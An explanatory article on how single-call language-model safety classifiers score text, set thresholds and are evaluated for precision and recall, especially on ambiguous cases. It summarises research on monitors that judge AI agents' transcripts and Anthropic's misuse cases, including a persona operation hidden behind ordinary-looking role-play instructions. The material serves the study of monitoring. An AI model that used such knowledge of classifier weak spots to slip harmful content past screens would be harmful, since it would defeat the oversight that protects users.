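# Single-call language-model classifiers on ambiguous cases: precision, recall and safety screening

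## What a single classification call does and how its errors are counted

Text classification means sorting text into classes, such as spam and not spam. Online services use it to find harmful content, and they increasingly use large language models to do it. These are programs that take in text and compute which words are likely to follow. The operator of a service writes a policy defining what counts as harmful, then sends the policy and the text to the model and asks for one label. Each such request is a single call. A call that returns "harmful" flags the text, whether the service then blocks it, passes it to another system or queues it for a reviewer.

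Operators run these calls on the requests that people type into chatbots and on the chatbots' answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives forum posts and product reviews as further examples. Models can also classify documents. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) had them pick out medical abstracts for literature reviews.

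A screen like this can let harmful content through or block people who meant no harm. How often it makes each error depends on the model and on a setting the operator chooses.

### From prompt to label

When a forum uses a language model to catch spam, each call starts with a prompt, which is everything that goes into the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for two open models that OpenAI tuned for this kind of work, puts the policy in the system message (the slot for standing instructions) and the post in the user message. The guide recommends four parts for the policy: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and a few short examples of borderline cases. Its sample spam policy allows a welcome note to a new subscriber and prohibits an irrelevant advertisement for gold rings. The prompt also specifies the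 form of the answer, such as a single character, 1 for a violation and 0 for none. In early tests, policies worked best at 400 to 600 tokens, the words and word pieces that a model works with. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduced accuracy slightly.

Policies for serious harm have much the same structure. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) includes one for cyber attacks. It blocks requests to break into accounts or write phishing emails, and allows education, defence and authorised security work. It also lists signs that favour blocking, such as a named victim, and signs that favour allowing, such as a mention of a client's penetration test.

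Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) found that, with a suitable yes/no prompt, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to almost 1. The operator ignores all other tokens and rescales these two into a score between 0 and 1:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

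If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compute the same quantity as exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n)), where y and n are the model's raw outputs (logits) for "yes" and "no".

A model may spread its answer over "Yes", "yes" and other spellings, so *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of each label's variants among the likeliest tokens. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the letters U and S for unsafe and safe, after checking that each is a single token in every model tested. It also keeps the probabilities from before the rescaling. This is a sensible precaution because 0.08 for "yes" and 0.02 for "no" also give a score of 0.80, even though 90% of the probability went to tokens that were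 not answers.

The last step compares the score with a threshold and flags the text if the score is at or above it. Calvi and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5, a common default. A post that scores 0.80 is flagged at 0.5 but not at 0.9, even though the model and its output are the same.

### Counting the errors

To measure how well a call works, an evaluator compares its labels with reference labels, which usually come from people. Suppose that 1,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The call flags 80 of the harmful messages and 45 of the harmless ones. Every message then belongs in one of four cells:

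| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |

"Positive" here means only that the call flagged the message, and "true" that the reference label agrees. Three measures follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the call flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 80 / 100 = 80%.
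- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the call flags: false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 45 / 900 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful: true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 80 / 125 = 64%.

More than a third of the flags in this example are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. Precision depends on this ratio and drops further when harmful messages are rarer.

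The two errors affect different people. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, a high false-positive rate means that the classifier blocks a lot of safe content, while a high false-negative rate (100% minus recall, so 20% here) means that it lets unsafe content reach users. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a classifier for Taiwan, reports from its own deployment that false positives also hurt the user experience and raise the operator's maintenance costs.

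Many studies combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, F1 is 71%. F1 is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it gives precision and recall equal weight, although one may matter more to an operator, and it leaves out true negatives.

Moving the threshold changes all of these figures. The table below continues the example with invented but plausible counts, where the original result used a threshold of 0.5.

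| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 93.5% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% | 94.1% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 90.0% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall. Precision usually falls as they rise, but not always. An evaluator can assess the score without relying on any one threshold, as *TWGuard* does, by sweeping the threshold from 0 to 1, plotting precision against recall, and reporting the area under the curve.

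The last column shows why accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor guide. A screen that never flags anything, as in the bottom row, scores 90% because 90% of the messages are harmless. The setting that catches 95 of the 100 harmful messages scores lower than that, and the setting with the best accuracy misses half of the harmful messages. Accuracy also depends on the share of harmful texts in the test. When Calvi and colleagues tested their base model before any safety training, it also never flagged a violation, but its accuracy was only 37.8% because most of the texts in their test were violations.

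Real classifiers can lose far more recall than the invented one does when the operator tightens the threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for safety screening and had it write out its reasoning before each label. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall averaged 76.9% and its false-positive rate 15.3% across nine test sets. Holding the false-positive rate to 5% cut recall to 46.0%, and holding it to 1% cut recall to 13.8%.

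### Bare words, reasoning and fine-tuning

All of this assumes that the operator has a score, but often the model returns only a word. Since the model normally prints the more likely label, this is equivalent to a fixed threshold of 0.5. Proboszcz and Cichosz measured the resulting loss with four older open models on 15 sets of medical abstracts. The area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.228 when the models answered in one word, 0.257 when they rated each abstract from 0 to 5, and 0.362 when the score came from token probabilities. Part of the gap arises because a one-word answer counts as a score of exactly 0 or 1, which cannot rank one flagged abstract above another, but an operator who has only one-word answers cannot rank them either.

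Token probabilities are getting harder to obtain from hosted models. Proboszcz and Cichosz report that GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI series to offer them when they wrote. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that they are not available for reasoning models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user of Google's forum reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not. The forum posts are users' reports, and the companies may change what they offer. Operators who run an open model on their own machines can still get token probabilities.

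Reasoning before the label changes the score. By the time the model reaches the label, it has already written a case for one answer, so the probability it gives a label tends to be close to 0 or 1. Chegini and colleagues found that for one harmless input, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. When scores bunch at the extremes, a stricter threshold does little to separate inputs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same Llama model had 40.0% recall without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Martin and Roger therefore don't use token probabilities for reasoning models and ask for a rating from 0 to 100 instead.

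Researchers disagree about whether reasoning improves the labels. Chegini and colleagues found that it generally raised accuracy, by up to 11.1% in models with task-specific training. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained one small Llama model twice on the same data, with and without written reasoning, and got F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42. Generating the reasoning again changed the final label on only about 5% of inputs, and Na estimates that a reasoning classifier uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as a small label-only one. Martin and Roger found that reasoning clearly helped in judging from transcripts whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody asked for. The tasks may explain the difference, since Na's test sets consist mostly of short prompts and replies, and Na expects reasoning to help where a policy takes several steps to apply.

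Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, produces a dedicated safety classifier. In the traditional design, people label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns from those labels without seeing the policy itself, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models and Shieldstral instead take the policy or question in the prompt and are fine-tuned to apply it better. The gains over an untuned model can be modest. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for the larger model on a public moderation set, against 80.4% for the general model it came from. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

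The gains from training are much larger for a very small model, and training also shifts the balance between false positives and false negatives. Shieldstral's base model, with 3 billion parameters, flagged nothing. After training on public safety data, it reached 90.8% precision but only 46.0% recall on a test of unfamiliar policies. Adding synthetic examples that contrast closely related kinds of harm raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 75.9%. A threshold that suits one version of a classifier may therefore be wrong for the next.

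Narrow training can also make a model follow its prompt less closely. Martin and Roger trained a model to detect harmful requests, then gave it similar texts and asked whether the user was French. The model still answered "yes" for the harmful ones, a mistake it had not made before the training. Further training on general instructions mostly fixed this but slightly reduced performance on the original task.

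## What makes a case ambiguous

Calculating precision and recall means treating every text as having a right label, but some texts that reach a safety screen are ambiguous and don't have one. Informed people applying the policy disagree about how to label them, or nobody could determine the label from the text alone. This happens when the text leaves out facts that matter, when the policy doesn't say where to draw the line, or when people differ about what is harmful. Ambiguous cases are easy to confuse with hard cases, which have a settled right label that models often miss. Missing facts, unclear policy, disagreement about harm and hard cases can all produce the same output, such as a score near 0.5, but they need different remedies.

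### Missing facts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a laptop without its password. The laptop's owner and a thief could type the same sentence. Even with a clearer policy or a better model, a classifier couldn't tell them apart from that sentence, though it might be able to with proof of purchase.

Biological research raises the same problem with much higher stakes. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models, Anthropic describes searching 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and finding roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

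Anthropic also describes five biology cases in detail, without asserting that any of the scientists intended harm. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for experiments on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and the company investigated further, partly because the application placed the work at a military research institute. That affiliation raised suspicion but didn't establish the purpose of the research. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

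In another case, a researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules to develop painkillers and other drugs. Some acted on targets involved in paralysis. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It wants to use information about accounts and institutions as well, and to offer the most advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users.

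Even a user's honest account of their work may be wrong about its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers assumed they were doing basic or defensive work. In the five recent cases, Anthropic could ban the accounts without establishing intent because the users had evaded its regional restrictions. An operator without such restrictions would have to act on uncertain evidence of intent.

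A case can be ambiguous because the text omits a fact about the service it comes from. Anthropic found a studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas on dating apps while advertising the apps as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play instructions, and no single exchange revealed the deception. To detect it, a classifier that receives one exchange would also need information about the advertising.

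### Vague policies

Suppose a pottery forum bans "excessive self-promotion", and a member answers a question about glazes at length and adds a link to her own shop. The moderators know everything relevant and have no strong feelings, but they can't tell from the rule whether one link is excessive. The forum could fix this by adding a sentence to the rule, for example that members may link to their own shop once in a post that answers a question.

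*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls a task "vague" when it doesn't clearly indicate where to draw the line, and "ambiguous" only when it gives too little information to identify a single interpretation.

The wording of a policy can decide a large share of verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked four models whether records of AI agents' actions were safe under a strict policy and a lenient one. The policies covered the same risks but differed in phrases such as "any violation" versus "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Nearly all of the changes were from unsafe to safe, because the models were following the policy.

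These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use. The records came from ASSEBench, a dataset in which people labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differ for about 10% of the dataset, but Weng and colleagues drew half of their ASSEBench sample from those records.

Operators can't write a rule for every borderline case, since models such as gpt-oss-safeguard work best with policies of a few hundred words.

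### Disagreement about what is harmful

Guerdan and colleagues ask whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch reader may know it as a slur from the Second World War.

Context helps, since the friendly meaning is more likely on a Packers fan site. But a Dutch visitor to that site could understand the joke and still find the word insulting. The operator then has to decide whose reaction counts, and could go by the site's regular users, the people the word describes, or its own staff. A better model might predict each group's answer more accurately, but the operator would still have to choose which group to follow.

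The choice matters because groups differ systematically. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people from different cultures and backgrounds often rated toxicity, hate speech and stereotyping differently. Combining all the ratings into one label can erase a smaller group's view. AI companies now make many of these choices themselves. In an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun calls this an uncomfortable position because the companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

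### Hard cases

"How do I kill a child process that won't stop?" is a harmless question about ending a computer program. Programmers would agree on that without needing more facts, a clearer rule or a vote. A weak classifier might still flag it because of the words "kill a child". A better model, or more training on similar examples, would fix that error.

Weng and colleagues found errors of this sort by rewording policies without changing their meaning, for instance by moving an exception to the start. Three people checked that each new version was equivalent to the original. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts came from such rewordings on records that had the same label under the strict and lenient standards. Neither the facts nor the policy can explain those changes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, equivalent rewordings changed no more verdicts than repeating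 the same prompt did, but 31% of its changes still fell in this category.

People can also agree on items that models find difficult. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human raters on software tasks, such as scoring summaries of code from 1 to 5. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. On summaries that all three human raters had scored the same for content, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached only 0.52 to 0.68. A five-point scale leaves more room for near misses than a choice between harmful and harmless, so these figures don't carry over directly to safety screening.

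An operator can often identify the problem with a case by checking what makes reviewers agree on it. If they agree after seeing the user's account history, facts were missing. If they agree after getting a more specific rule, the policy was vague. If they still disagree after both, they probably disagree about harm itself. If they agreed from the start and only the model differed, the case was hard for the model.

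### Scoring a classifier when raters disagree

When raters disagree, evaluators usually take the majority answer as the reference label. In the invented example below, ten people rate each of four messages.

| Message | Raters who say "harmful" | Majority label | Call's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | Harmful | Flag |
| B | 6 of 10 | Harmful | Flag |
| C | 6 of 10 | Harmful | Flag |
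| D | 4 of 10 | Harmless | Don't flag |

Measured against the majority labels, the call has 100% precision and 100% recall. Yet 12 of the 40 individual ratings contradict it.

A soft label preserves the split among raters. Message B gets a label of 0.6, so flagging it adds 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive. Precision becomes (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 73%. Recall divides the same 2.2 by the sum of the labels for all four messages, 2.6, which gives 85%. These figures take into account the raters who disagree with the classifier's output, whereas the majority figures measure only how often it matches the view of most raters.

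Guerdan and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that soft labels are meaningful only if the raters resemble the people who will use the system and carelessness hasn't distorted the ratings. A six-to-four split could reflect a real dispute or four people misreading the question.

Forcing raters to choose one answer also loses information. An even split over whether a comment is toxic can mean that each half is certain, or that all the raters consider both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that an evaluator can't work out which answers raters found reasonable from forced choices alone, unless the instructions cover what to do when more than one seems right. They recommend adding a "Maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable.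 Where that isn't possible, raters can select every answer they consider reasonable. An operator can then choose a rule, such as blocking any comment that a third of raters think could reasonably count as toxic.

The choice of labels can change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, including one on toxic comments. On that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when compared with forced-choice labels. When the researchers took account of all reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first at matching people's allow-or-block decisions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse. The later conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports a loss of up to 31% from choosing a model by forced-choice labels.

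These results depend on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who answered "No" would also have accepted "Yes", and they tried a range of values. The study shows that forced choices can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model, but not how often that happens in practice.

Disagreement among raters can also make a model look better than people. He and colleagues examined ratings of how well commit messages (notes that programmers attach to changes in code) explained the reason for a change. On the messages that divided the six raters most, GPT-4's agreement with their median score was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. This comparison is unfair because only GPT-4 was compared with a median, which smooths out individual quirks. When they compared each rater with the median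 of the other five, the raters' agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

Selecting items because raters disagreed on them also distorts comparisons between those raters and a model. On code summaries that divided the raters, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at judging content. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the model's place and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries counted as disputed. That human showed a similar lead. People will score badly on items chosen because they disagreed with each other, so anyone outside the group looks good by comparison. An evaluator who wants to know whether a safety classifier matches human moderators on disputed cases should therefore compare it with a moderator whose ratings were not used to select them.

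### A ceiling on accuracy

Let p be the share of informed people who would call a text harmful. If the reference label comes from a randomly chosen informed person, no classifier working from that text can have an expected error rate below min(p, 1 − p).

Take p = 0.6. A classifier that flags the text will match the label 60% of the time, and one that doesn't will match it 40% of the time. Guessing doesn't help. A classifier that flags the text with probability q is right with probability

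0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Accuracy is highest when q = 1, where it equals 60%, so the error rate can't fall below 40%. If a fifth of a test set consists of such texts and everyone agrees on the rest, the average error can't fall below 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, and the highest possible score is 92%.

Majority labels raise the maximum accuracy a classifier can reach on an ambiguous case, but not to 100%. If 60% of people would call a case harmful (p = 0.6), three randomly chosen raters will produce a "harmful" majority about 65% of the time, and seven will do so about 71% of the time. With enough raters, the majority label becomes almost certain and a classifier can match it nearly every time, even though 40% of people would still disagree with it.

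The bound applies only to the information in the input. If p is 0.6 because raters can't tell whether a user is a locksmith or a burglar, verified credentials may move it close to 0 or 1. More background may not change p when the raters simply disagree about a joke.

In practice nobody knows p exactly. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) applies the bound to sorting documents by a yes/no question. It takes p from a large model's token probabilities and treats the model's answers as the truth, which suits its goal of reproducing those answers at lower cost. In safety screening, however, the model's probability is only an estimate of how people would divide. A model might give "harmful" a probability of 0.98 for a text that splits people evenly. The formula would then give a minimum error of 2% when the real minimum is 50%. The risk of such an underestimate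 is greater when models reason in writing first, because their scores then tend to be extreme.

### Dropping disputed items from a test

Some evaluators avoid these difficulties by removing disputed items. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, which compared seven automated safety judges. Two were Llama Guard models, which Meta fine-tuned for safety classification, and five were general language models with different instructions for judging harm. The judges labelled about 563,000 pairs of prompts and chatbot replies.

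Jeon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average share of pairs of judges that give an item the same label. Chance agreement is the share expected if the judges applied labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. If judges call 15% of items harmful, for example, chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%. Judges who agree 80% of the time would then have a kappa of only 0.22.

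The seven judges had a kappa of 0.23. Jeon and colleagues then kept only the items that either none or at least five of the judges had called harmful. This removed 45.4% of the data and raised kappa to 0.81. Much of that rise was inevitable, because they selected the items for agreement. The rule also treated the two labels unequally, since it kept an item if five judges called it harmful and two called it safe, but dropped it if two called it harmful and five called it safe.

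A low kappa among models doesn't show that people would disagree, because the judges used different definitions of harm. StrongReject, which scores how far a reply complies with a harmful request, had a kappa of 0.03 with a judge based on Claude. SorryBench and AILuminate, two judges with more similar definitions, had a kappa of 0.67. Many of the disputed items may have a clear answer under any one of these definitions.

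Jeon and colleagues also tested the judges on a separate set of about 43,000 items with reference labels from two public benchmarks. Comparing the results on all items with those on the subset with strong agreement directly tests whether dropping disputed items inflates a classifier's scores. Ettin-150M, in the first row, is a small classifier they trained on the majority votes of the seven judges.

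| Classifier | Precision, all → agreed | Recall, all → agreed | F1, all → agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M | 51.9% → 95.6% | 57.8% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 80.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 33.2% | 38.5% → 49.9% |
| Claude judge | 19.0% → 100% | 99.4% → 99.7% | 31.9% → 99.9% |
| StrongReject | 17.2% → 100% | 90.0% → 93.1% | 28.9% → 96.4% |

Every F1 score was higher on the agreed items than on the full set, and the ranking changed. The Claude judge did worse than Llama Guard 4 on the full set but was almost perfect on the agreed items. On the full set, it flagged about a quarter of the items, and most of those flags were wrong according to the reference labels. An operator who looked only at the agreed items would not see this problem.

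The perfect precision scores are artificial, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. An item counts as safe only if every judge on the panel called it safe, so none of them can have wrongly flagged a safe item. Ettin-150M was not on the panel, so its rise from 54.7% to 80.0% is better evidence, although it was trained on the panel's votes, which probably helped it on items where the panel agreed. The scores on the full set may also be misleading, because the reference labels describe the prompts while the judges assessed the replies, and a chatbot can give a harmless reply to a harmful prompt.

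Results with human ratings are more mixed. When He and colleagues looked only at commit messages with unanimous scores, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 0.41 to 0.87 on how well a message described the change, but fell from 0.75 to 0.58 on how well it explained the reason. They attribute low values for newer models on the same unanimous items to skewed scores. When most items have the same score, chance agreement is high and a few errors lower the coefficient sharply. Raters were unanimous on only 34 of the 400 messages for the first question and 85 for the second.

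Keeping disputed items and giving each a single label can instead make models look worse. In their 2024 paper, Guerdan and colleagues argue that a model should get credit for any answer that is correct under a reasonable interpretation. In a simulation, single labels understated models' performance by this standard, and the gap grew with the share of disputed items. But when the only labels are harmful and harmless, and both are reasonable, any answer counts as correct.

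Suppose a classifier gets 81 of 90 clear items right and matches the majority on 6 of 10 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 90% if the evaluator drops the disputed items, 87% with majority labels, and 91% if either answer counts. All three figures are correct, but only the 87% depends on how the classifier handled the disputed items. In use, the classifier will still have to block or allow each of them. If evaluators reported accuracy separately for clear and disputed items, along with the share of each, an operator could estimate performance on its own mix of traffic.

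## How single calls perform on clear and on ambiguous inputs

Language models are much less accurate on ambiguous inputs than on clear ones. In studies that score the two groups separately, capable models usually match the reference label on about 90% to 98% of clear inputs and about two-thirds of ambiguous ones, and some do far worse. The most direct measurements come from political science and hospital reporting, because tests of safety filters mostly exclude borderline content from their scores.

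### Texts that divide people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models with people on 14 tasks from published political science research, such as identifying negative campaigning or moral rhetoric. For each task, the three researchers and the models labelled the same random sample of 100 texts, using the same written instructions. The researchers didn't discuss difficult texts with each other, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

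The researchers set aside one of the three people's labels for each text and counted the text as ambiguous if the other two people disagreed. They then compared the models' labels with the one set aside, and repeated this for each of the three people. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the models matched the set-aside label on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. On the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. Random guessing would give 50%.

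This method understates the gap. When three people choose between two labels, every disputed text splits them two to one. If the researchers set aside the dissenter, the other two agree, so the text counts as clear and a model that sides with the majority is marked wrong. Removing these cases puts agreement on unanimous texts at roughly 93% for the first seven tasks. The 66% needs no correction because when the other two people disagree, the third always holds the majority view. It therefore measures how often models sided with the majority on disputed texts.

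Unclear instructions caused some of the ambiguity. For one task, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the more detailed instructions. Other operators may gain less from rewriting their instructions, since the people who applied these new rules had also written them and had already labelled the same texts once.

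Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online workers. Like the models, these workers disagreed more on the texts that divided the researchers, but they matched the researchers less often than the models did. A test that uses such workers' labels as its reference could therefore count the workers' mistakes as model errors.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a chatbot conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. Here too, the more people agreed, the better a model matched their most common rating. On unanimous turns, the model's agreement with people was 0.93 when it chose between two ratings but only 0.63 on a graded scale. As with the code summaries that He and colleagues studied, agreement among people doesn't guarantee that a model will do well.

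### When "uncertain" is a possible answer

A safety screen with two labels forces the model to choose, even when the policy doesn't settle the case. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when they can decline to choose. Minnesota hospitals must report 29 kinds of serious event to the state, and staff normally read each incident report to decide whether it qualifies. The researchers generated 5,074 incident reports and asked 15 models to label each one "reportable", "non-reportable" or "uncertain".

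Of these reports, 3,455 contained everything needed for a decision. Another 1,362 left out a decisive fact, which the model could ask for before answering. The remaining 257 contained all the facts, but the state's rules didn't cover the case or contradicted each other, so "uncertain" was the right answer. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, complete reports | Accuracy, missing fact | Accuracy, uncertain cases | Uncertain cases labelled "reportable" |
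|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 75.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 60.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally accurate on complete reports, but GPT-5.5 recognised two-thirds of the uncertain cases, while GPT-5 recognised fewer than one in ten. An operator who tested them only on clear cases would have missed this difference.

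Nine of the 15 models labelled more than 65% of the uncertain cases "reportable". Han and colleagues warn that this would overwhelm hospital staff with false alarms. The wrong label matters little if a person reviews every flagged report, because "reportable" and "uncertain" cases then get the same review. It matters more if a flag automatically blocks a user, because the rules don't support that decision.

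The results for missing facts are probably better than a single call would achieve, because a single call doesn't allow for questions. GPT-5.5 asked no questions in 16% of these cases, and GPT-OSS-120B asked none in 77%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on them was 21 points lower than on complete reports. Three models with medical training, including MedGemma, almost never asked questions and got only 35% to 42% of these cases right, but they were also weak on complete reports.

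The cases are synthetic, with details drawn from real Japanese incident reports. Two patient-safety experts checked 30 of the uncertain cases and agreed that all were uncertain. However, the 257 cases come from only 11 gaps in the rules, with about two dozen versions of each. A model that recognises one gap will probably get many versions of it right, so these percentages are weaker evidence about other gaps, or other policies, than a sample of 257 would suggest.

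### Rewording the policy

A call can also be unreliable because its label depends on irrelevant details of the prompt. Weng and colleagues reworded policies without changing their meaning, by restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. They compared 150 clear with 150 ambiguous records from ASSEBench, counting a record as ambiguous if its strict and lenient labels differed.

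Models sometimes change their answer even when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which the verdict changed between identical runs. Without this correction, GPT-5.4 mini would have looked like the model most sensitive to wording, because it changed 6.8% of its verdicts between identical runs, compared with 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

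After the correction, moving the exceptions changed between 2.7% and 9.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. The largest single effect came from restructuring the sentences, which changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. In one clear case, which people had labelled safe under both standards, an agent found a public-health article and republished it in a blog post. DeepSeek V3.2 labelled this safe in all three runs with the original policy. It switched to "unsafe", citing copyright, when the policy used synonyms such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", and also when the exceptions came first.

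The table shows the changes for clear and ambiguous records separately. The first two columns combine the corrected results for all three kinds of rewording. The last two show the results of replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts.

| Model | Reworded, clear | Reworded, ambiguous | Strict to lenient, clear | Strict to lenient, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
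| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.7% | 3.8% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Gemini's figures for rewording are high because they include every unreadable answer as a change. Without those answers, its rate of change on clear records was about 6.5%.

Rewording changed verdicts on clear records almost as often as on ambiguous ones. About 90% of ASSEBench is clear, so most of the changes would fall on clear records in the dataset's natural mix. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share would be (0.9 × 3.3) / (0.9 × 3.3 + 0.1 × 4.0), or 88%. An operator who sends only ambiguous cases for review would miss nearly all of the changes on clear records.

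Nakamura and colleagues, by contrast, found that for most of their models, small changes to the prompt affected labels significantly more on texts that divided people. Their results probably differ from those of Weng and colleagues because the two studies define ambiguity differently. Suppose an agent shares a customer's first name with a delivery firm. Everyone might call that unsafe under a strict privacy policy and safe under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues would count this record as ambiguous, even though people applying the same policy would agree on it. Their results therefore don't show that wording matters equally on clear cases and on cases where people applying the same policy disagree. Their samples were also small, with only 50 ambiguous records for every model except GPT-5.4 mini.

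When the policy changed from strict to lenient, the four models changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on the clear records. People gave these records the same label under both standards, so a model that applied the standards as people did would have changed none. The models may have applied the lenient policy too loosely, or the policy may have been more lenient than the standard that the human labellers used. Weng and colleagues wrote their own strict and lenient policies, and the lenient one instructed the model to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

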